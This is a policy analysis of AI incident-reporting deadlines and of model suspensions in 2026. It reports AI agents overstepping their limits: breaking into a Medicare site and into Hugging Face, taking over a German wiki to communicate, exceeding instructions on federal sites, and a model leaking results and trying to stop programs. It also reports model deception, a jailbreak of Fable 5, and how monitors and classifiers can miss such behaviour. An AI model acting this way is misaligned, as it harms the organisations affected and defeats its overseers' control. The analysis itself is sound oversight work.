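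The Article 73 deadline also runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This phrase may cover only cases where the deployer has to report in the provider's place because it cannot reach the provider. It might also mean that the provider's 15 days can start while the benefits office is still deciding whether to tell the provider. The draft guidance reduces this risk by interpreting the deployer's duty to tell the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours.

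State laws differ on when the reporting deadline starts to run. California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts from "discovering" the incident. Illinois counts from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw that conclusion. New York has the same test but adds an alternative, joined by "or", that counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that had the facts on Monday but met to "determine" the matter on Friday could argue that its 72 hours began on Friday. The better reading is that the clock starts at whichever comes first, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise add little.

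New York and Illinois also impose the reporting duty on every frontier developer, but can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

### Incomplete reports and untouched evidence

A company rarely understands an incident within 72 hours, or even 15 days, so Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report if that is necessary to report on time, with a complete one to follow. The state laws initially require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. Someone who knows the facts could write that in half an hour. The Code's four-weekly updates are a better model than the state laws, which let a developer amend its report but don't require it to, so an early mistake could stay on the record.

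The first report also affects the repair, because Article 73(6) requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the benefits system's engineers test a new refusal threshold without keeping the old version, nobody may be able to establish why the system refused those claims. According to Freshfields, the draft guidance warns about other changes, including replacing components involved in the incident, overwriting data and modifying logs.

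The rule still allows urgent repairs, because the provider has to inform the authority first but doesn't have to wait for its permission. If the first report takes an hour, the repairs start an hour later. Suspension is also compatible with the rule, because a system that has been switched off and left unchanged can still be examined. A rollback is riskier, so before starting one the provider should save the faulty version, its settings and its logs, as well as the claims that revealed the problem.

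The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and immediately notify the Commission. Some incidents will also need separate reports under other laws. For example, a leak of personal data has its own 72-hour deadline. If a company already has equivalent reporting duties under EU rules for its sector, Article 73 may cover only the fundamental-rights part of the incident.

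### Thirty days for an audit report

Illinois is the only one of the three states whose law deals directly with audit results. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the results. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state.

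The 30-day deadline is ten times as long as the 72 hours for an incident, and it starts only when the developer receives the finished report. If an auditor notices the disconnected filter in the first week of a three-month audit, the state might not hear about it for almost four months. The copy it receives could also lack important details, because developers may redact material to protect public safety or their own cybersecurity. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it.

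Thirty days seems reasonable for most findings in such a report, like a missing procedure or an outdated document, but it is far too long for a critical one. A developer could fix this in its contract with the auditor by requiring the auditor to report any critical finding on the day it is confirmed, and allowing the auditor to tell the state if the developer does not respond. If the finding reveals a critical safety incident, the 72-hour period starts when the developer learns the facts, even if the auditor has not finished the report.

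### Inside the company

Officials can't be notified promptly if the finding goes no further than a product manager. Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should interpret these responsibilities and treats the measure as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. In practice, the owner is the manager who has to deal with the risk, and the people responsible for assurance check whether that manager has done so.

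Measure 8.1 does not set a number of hours for passing on a finding. A provider could reasonably require that the owner and the safety officer be told of a critical finding within an hour, and the board committee that oversees risk the same day. The auditor should be able to contact that committee directly, so that the person whose product is at fault does not control when everyone else finds out.

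Illinois requires large developers to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting company activities that they believe pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. A report that arrives just after a quarterly meeting could take nearly three months to reach the board. A company that is serious about the channel would send critical reports to directors within a day.

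### Deployers, users and publication

The provider of a high-risk system must tell its deployers when it takes corrective action, and it should do so before the public announcement. A benefits office, for example, needs time to stop the overnight batch of refusal letters and call in caseworkers. The provider should tell deployers which versions and functions have the fault, what it has switched off, and what they need to do that day.

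The people the system has already refused need to know before their time to appeal runs out. If they have 30 days, about 180 more people with valid claims miss the deadline each week the office waits. The office doesn't yet know which refusals were wrong, but it can extend the deadline for everyone it refused and write first to the claimants without payslips. It should avoid telling everyone that their refusal was a mistake, since 91 per cent of the refusals were probably correct.

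Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models and may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules. One rule is to follow the signatory's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot let the signatory delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

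For the disconnected filter, the limit of 30 business days would be twice as long as the three-week repair. The limit is useful mainly because it prevents a provider from keeping a fault secret by never finishing the repair. But it is a maximum, and should not become the normal time for telling authorities, who can receive the details confidentially long before the public does.

### One finding on every clock

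Suppose outside testers report the disconnected filter on Monday 11 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. The provider has signed the Code and operates in all three states.

| Time since the testers' email | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours: Monday, 10:00 | The testers' email arrives | The provider can normally delay their publication until 22 February at the latest, leaving aside public holidays |
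| 1 hour | Staff reproduce the fault, save the evidence and close the overnight service | No incident report |
| 3 hours | The safety officer tells the board committee and affected customers | The provider must reassess the risk and update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time |
| 52 hours: Wednesday, 14:00 | Staff find that one customer received detailed help with a dangerous pathogen; nobody is known to be ill | Still no incident report |
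| 191 hours: Tuesday 19 January, 09:00 | Health officials tell the provider that this customer has carried out an attack; one person is dead, 60 are seriously ill and more may die | The incident deadlines start |
| 215 hours: Wednesday 20 January, 09:00 | | Latest time to tell a suitable authority of the imminent danger |
| 263 hours: Friday 22 January, 09:00 | | New York and Illinois reports due |
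| 29 January | | Code report due because of the death |
| 3 February | | California report due |

Article 73 does not apply to the overnight service, because it is not a high-risk system. If the benefits office's auditor reported on the same Monday and the European duties already applied, the office would have until Tuesday under the draft guidance to tell the provider. If the provider first learned of the incident on Tuesday, it would have to file its own report no later than 27 January.

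Telling someone about the filter would have been most useful at 52 hours, when the police might still have prevented the attack. None of the fixed legal deadlines for reporting incidents had started by then, so a provider that relied on them to decide when to report would have called the police six days too late. The later reports would still help officials investigate and might prevent a second attack.

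### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

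OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

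About 92 days passed between the breach and the Prime Minister's office learning of it. OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to write to the agency, and the last nine days passed within the Australian government. A requirement to notify the agency within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach would have cut the 29 days by about 26. It would not have shortened the other two delays. Shortening the first would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely.

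*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. But neither OpenAI nor the agency could have been sure of that in June, and anyone else who knew of the weakness could have used it all summer.

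On the published facts, OpenAI probably did not miss any of the American deadlines. The breach killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, and there is no indication that the agent deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. If the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, a report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But it is doubtful that the Code covers an internal agent's attack on a website outside Europe, and the report would have gone to Brussels rather than Australia. None of the rules in the table of deadlines requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into.

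*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about a group of agents that had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face by another group of OpenAI agents was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

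### Fast notice or accurate notice?

Companies have some good reasons to wait. An early report may be wrong, and a regulator that receives hundreds of false alarms will start to skim reports. News of an unrepaired fault can help attackers. Lawyers may also worry that a report will look like an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal notes that, for general-purpose models, the Commission does not treat reporting a serious incident as one.

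A false alarm often does little harm compared with waiting. Suppose two other benefits offices of the same size use the same software. If they have the fault too, and the provider spends two weeks finding the cause before it warns them, they will wrongly refuse about 720 more people. If the provider warns them at once, each office might recheck 100 refusals at 40 minutes each, or about 133 hours of work in total. Even if the chance that they had the fault were only one in ten, that would average less than two hours of work for each wrongful refusal avoided, assuming the recheck finds the fault and the offices then stop the refusals.

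Confidential reporting partly addresses the worry about attackers. In California, the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. California, New York and Illinois all exempt these reports from their public records laws. But the public may then learn only what appears in the states' annual summaries, which are anonymous and combine many incidents. The first summaries are not due until 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

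Accuracy matters more when the recipient will do something drastic or hard to reverse. A provider that tells a hospital to switch off a diagnostic system should be fairly sure that it has the right system. But whoever reports a finding can usually separate what they have observed from what they suspect. The benefits auditor could write on the first day that 36 of 400 sampled refusals were wrong, that missing payslips may be the cause, and that nobody has yet checked the other offices. That report would still be accurate if the cause turned out to be something else.

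The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email offered evidence and a briefing, but it sat unread in a public inbox. New York and Illinois require large developers to give the state three named contacts so officials can reach them quickly. Providers need a similar list of contacts at their deployers and at the agencies they may have to warn. They should telephone if nobody has acknowledged a critical notice within an hour or two.

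## What happened when AI developers suspended models in 2026?

No AI developer is publicly known to have suspended a model in 2026 because of a formal audit. Anthropic suspended two models after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak and the US government intervened. OpenAI halted work on several models after its own staff or security tools detected unwanted behaviour.

The cases are good evidence of how quickly a developer can switch a model off, and they give some idea of what it checks before switching the model back on. They are much weaker evidence of how a company responds to a graded audit finding with a deadline and a follow-up audit. The sample is also biased, because a company that kept its model running after a serious finding had no suspension to announce. Only Anthropic's suspension took a model away from the public. OpenAI's halts interrupted its own research, where stopping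 does much less harm to other people.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. By 12 June the government had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, and that day it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models.

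Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In a blog post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 last replied just before 9.58 pm, and the next attempt failed at 9.59, so Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to cut off that account. This seems fast for a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though an automated attack could do a lot of damage in that time.

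Anthropic suspended more access than the US order required. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need nationality checks. Such checks would have let Americans keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic would have had to ask a very large number of people for identity documents.

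Nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. An American attacker could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and a translator in Lisbon who used Fable 5 to check grammar posed no risk. Blocking cybersecurity requests from all users would have fit the fault much better without disrupting most people's work.

#### Anthropic's objection and the government's case

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models had completed the same tasks in its retests. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it asked to demonstrate the one exploit did so.

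One of the eight was Opus 4.8, the replacement for Fable 5 recommended in the error message in Willison's log. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker who switched to it could have continued the same tasks. The users who lost something were those who needed Fable 5 for work that Opus 4.8 does less well.

These retests, however, cover only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, which Anthropic described on 12 June as minor and previously known. A weaker model might match Fable 5 on easy cases and fall far behind on difficult ones, so the retests can't rule out that the same technique would have been more useful against other software. Anthropic's broader evidence is that internal and outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one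 that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and on the day of the order the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to remove a model from commercial use, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

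Much less is known about the government's reasoning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and the order cited national security. Still, a case for acting quickly is easy to make. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, and an official who heard that someone had bypassed them could not have known at first how much of the ability the technique unlocked.

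That argument supports a short suspension while experts work out how serious the jailbreak is, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep Fable 5 offline for two and a half weeks. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and government testers could presumably have checked that claim within a few days. Perhaps the testers found something that neither side has published, but on the public evidence, the suspension lasted longer than the fault justified.

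Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June the company described a demonstration in which the model identified a few vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it added that the model had also written code to exploit one. The addition doesn't change much if every other model could write the same code, but it is a reason not to grade a finding solely on what the developer reports on the first day.

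#### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic repaired the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look harmful. The company had already set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only low-risk material. Anthropic considers the Amazon jailbreak to be one of this kind.

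The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If exactly 99 per cent of attempts failed and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic answers that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 100 suspicious requests from one account ought to attract attention. The figure also applies only to the reported technique, so it is much stronger evidence that Anthropic fixed this jailbreak than that the classifier would block others.

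The repair affects legitimate users because the classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how many. If programmers sent five million requests a day to Fable 5 and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 500, that would be 10,000 extra mistakes a day. Anthropic tells the user when a request is blocked and passes it to Opus 4.8, so most of these people get a weaker answer instead of none. This is a sensible fallback, and much less disruptive than suspending the whole model.

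Most of the added oversight was automatic, and the main human part was a new team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks, proposed its severity scale, and promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It did not say that people would review more of Fable 5's ordinary output, which would hardly be practical with so many users.

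Anthropic's tests of the new classifier and tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, supported the model's return. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If that judgement covered the old safeguards too, the results cast doubt on the original order as much as they support lifting it. Only Anthropic has reported the centre's judgement, and it did not give the number of attempts or the success rate.

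On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public could use the model again from 1 July. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but Anthropic knew who those organisations were and what they wanted it for. Almost anyone could open an account to use Fable 5, so Anthropic had to rely on the safeguards.

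### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's first case involved a model that only its own staff could use. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff noticed unwanted behaviour during limited, monitored use. In one incident, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

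OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these faults, partly because those tests suited models that worked on shorter tasks. The company paused all internal access after "incidents like these", which suggests more than one. It gives no date for the first incident or the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how long it took to act.

The pause could not reverse all the effects of the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other researchers had already seen its method, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite the submission. This leak helped people train a small language model more efficiently. If it had contained customers' data, suspending the model afterwards would not have recovered the data.

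Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines each session as a whole instead of single steps. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who inspects the session and decides whether to continue. This form of human oversight gives people much less to read than approving every action would, but it still depends on users taking the alerts seriously. Some of Anthropic's paid testers approved obviously dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones.

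To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI does not say how many sessions it replayed, and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour. If the company replayed 30 independent sessions, for example, and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

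The "low severity" label is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm. But an auditor would want to grade the attempt by the harm it could have done, just as financial auditors grade a broken control by the errors it might let through.

OpenAI restored limited access and kept monitoring the model. By 20 July, several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It was also adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. These adjustments are reasonable if someone repeats the replay test after each one.

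### The halts after the Hugging Face break-in

On the same day that OpenAI published this fairly reassuring account, it found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking cybersecurity tests, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models have. A company's oversight of one use of its models may not extend to a riskier use, even if that oversight is good. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had already invested heavily in monitoring models' written reasoning, but that these monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests.

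OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged similar activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided the test could continue.

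In early July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests then resumed. But the people in charge of the response did not know how significant the earlier observations were, and they repaired the service without understanding what the agents were doing. By 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again, and the break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

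Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the company as a customer the next day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, connected them to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI acted within a day of the last alert, but 22 days after the June alert and at least seven weeks after the first sighting. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it used "should" instead of "could", which is the fairer word for the June decision. Even a modest suspicion was enough to justify stopping a test, because stopping would have delayed some research results but would not have left customers without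 a service or claimants without money.

#### What OpenAI stopped and what it left running

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had done most of the damage, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company later deactivated the model. OpenAI also paused the use of advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It paused training for two weeks, but only reinforcement learning.

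OpenAI did not suspend GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had played a smaller part, and kept its products available throughout. Agents running on Sol had copied some private test data from Hugging Face and made it public. Customers use Sol with safeguards that the tests had left out. OpenAI later compared the two set-ups and found that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100.

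Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to a choice between suspending a model in public use and tightening oversight of it. OpenAI was probably right to keep Sol running, because the fault had appeared under conditions that did not apply to ordinary users, and suspending Sol would have disrupted many of them. But OpenAI published the comparison on 26 August, more than five weeks after it had identified its agents as the attackers. It would have been better to run the comparison in the first few days and restrict Sol's riskier functions until it had the results.

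#### The new monitoring and the restart

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Automatic detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at once. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

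The last part makes doubt a reason to stop, which reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test went on because staff saw no need to stop it. Software can still do a lot in an hour, and OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. It also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart.

OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A test that cost $1 million to run would therefore need about another $200,000 for monitoring, which is substantial but something a company can plan for. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts' estimates that the computing power for investigating the break-in alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

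OpenAI restarted its research one workload at a time. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked whether each remaining workload met the new security rules, giving priority to safety research. It used smaller training runs to observe the models' behaviour and test the safeguards before restarting its largest planned run on 28 August. This is similar to giving the benefits system 5 per cent of its claims first.

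The evidence for the new monitoring is mainly retrospective. OpenAI ran its current monitors on records of the incident and concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors, and a known attack is easier to detect than an unfamiliar one. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation two days before the large run restarted, but OpenAI's account does not suggest that the restart needed their approval.

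### Astra's "Critical" cyber rating

While it was still dealing with the break-in, OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, was much better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, and nobody had found a fault in it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

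OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, without waiting to confirm the rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI also voluntarily told the US government it would delay the release. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, which is also the reasoning behind the safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice.

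On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI cited several results in support of the release. On a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals and exclude the effect of the separate classifiers.

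In another experiment, OpenAI gave the models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not say in the announcement how many tests it ran. Even if Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Astra might also have recognised that some of the tests were tests.

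OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the public model mid-task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. ChatGPT users may have to review a paused task before it continues. The company expected the checks to interrupt some harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from fixing their own security weaknesses. Anthropic had accepted similar drawbacks to bring back Fable 5.

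### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. The company had planned to release the model in October, but its own researchers found it too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

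News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) or cancelled it (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The difference would have mattered much more if customers had lost a model they used, but they still had GPT-6 Astra and went without only an improvement. Gangwar reports that the new version was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so the improvement was closely related to the fault.

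Holding the model back was therefore a much easier decision than suspending Fable 5. An organisation willing to delay a release may be far less willing to switch off a model people rely on, so this case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do after a critical finding about a running model.

GPT-6 Astra, which stayed in use, had been public for less than four weeks and presumably had a good deal in common with the newer model. The tests that revealed deception in the newer model were worth running again on Astra, in case it had the same fault and no one had noticed. None of the reports mentions whether OpenAI did this.

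The decision came three days after another pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. Within hours, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It also warned the agencies concerned, though the incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information.

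OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is too vague because it doesn't specify the safeguards, the tests they must pass or who has to be confident. The benefits office's rule, to stop again if three or more of about 100 refusals are wrong, would be much harder to bend under commercial pressure.

### Where the time went

| Case | Who found the problem | Time to action | What stopped | Oversight added | Evidence for return |
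|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon researchers | Under 5 hours from the government's order | Both models, for everyone | New classifier; team watching for jailbreak reports | Classifier tests; government testing |
| Long-running model | OpenAI staff | Not published | All internal access | Monitoring of whole sessions | Replay of past failures |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI staff and security tools | Same day as the July alert; at least 7 weeks from the first sighting | Tests, some training and one internal model | Wider monitoring; a pause unless staff can show a false alarm | Checks of each workload; smaller training runs |
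| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI researchers | Before release | The planned release | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Switching off a model took hours in the cases where the timing is public. The long delay was at OpenAI, where staff first saw the agents misbehaving in May but the company did not decide to stop until July. A faster off switch would not have shortened that delay. The people who dealt with the service failure in July did not understand the significance of what staff had seen in May.

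A formal finding might have helped here. An auditor who saw the same activity would have had to write it down, grade it and send it to a named person with a deadline for replying. The on-call staff who received the June alert could then have looked up the finding and seen that the problem was a month old. This assumes that the audit covered internal tests and that the auditor was looking at the logs in those weeks, since an annual audit in March would have missed the activity.

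## What do suspensions in public services and driverless cars show?

The AI developers' suspensions in 2026 are all recent, and most affected only the developers' own research. Welfare agencies and driverless-car companies have been stopping and repairing automated systems for longer, and faults in those systems hurt the public, so more is known about what happened afterwards.

### Rotterdam's fraud-risk model

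From 2017, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to call in for a check. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that the model calculated a risk score from 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city selected the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average.

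Two audits in early 2021 reached different conclusions. The city's internal auditors judged that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, according to the government's answers in *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), a record from the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Two months later, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), by the city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the model might be biased, for example because it used low literacy, which can stand in for ethnic background. The city had not done enough to prevent bias, and the people it called in could not find out what part the model had played.

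The audit office had identified a missing safeguard and a likely harm but had not measured the harm. The city could have measured it, because its developers had written a test for whether the model selected too many people from particular groups. Braun and colleagues learned that nobody had used the test.

The city accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations in April 2021, but it is unclear when the city stopped using the model. Braun and colleagues date the decision to stop to mid-2021, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives an end date of February 2022. The delay was therefore between two and ten months. If the city spread its checks evenly over the year, it selected roughly 200 to 800 more people in that time.

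The dates may describe different events. The Rotterdam city government's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) explains that staff built the last version of the algorithm in 2020 and finished the checks based on its scores during 2021. A city can stop scoring people and still be checking those on an old list. It should record the dates of the last score and the last check that relied on one, because the scores can affect people until that check is finished.

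Some of the people selected only had to show documents, such as bank statements. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of all benefits. The city disputes part of this account. Gemeente Rotterdam's *'Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers'* (2023) describes the check as a periodic conversation, not a fraud investigation, and says that most of the problems found are mistakes that need correcting.

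Rotterdam already had human oversight, and in one respect it was well designed. An official carried out every check and did not know whether the model or another method had selected the person, so the score could not influence the official's judgement. But this could not correct a bias in who was selected. If two groups make mistakes on their forms equally often but the model selects one group twice as often, that group will have twice as many people repaying money, even if every official is fair.

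#### What replaced the model

The city switched to choosing people at random. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten* (2022), a minister reports that the city defended the model by saying that it could not check everyone within one or two years and that the model spared people who were unlikely to have a problem. The first point is a reason to check only a sample, which the city could also choose at random.

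The second point has some force, though not much. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024) reports that 89 per cent of the checks in 2023 found the benefit lawful. At that rate, 1,000 random checks would find about 110 problems. The city's evaluation had found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection, so 1,000 checks selected by the model would find about 165. Suspending the model would leave about 55 more problems undetected for every 1,000 checks, a small loss while the city investigated possible discrimination.

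Random checks also produced better evidence, because results from people the old model had selected would have carried its biases into a new one. The city therefore planned to train the replacement only on people chosen at random. It hoped to start using the new model in 2023 but had paused the work by that summer. According to the Algorithm Register, the city could not rule out bias from information related to origin, such as language skills, and it stopped developing the model, so the suspension became permanent.

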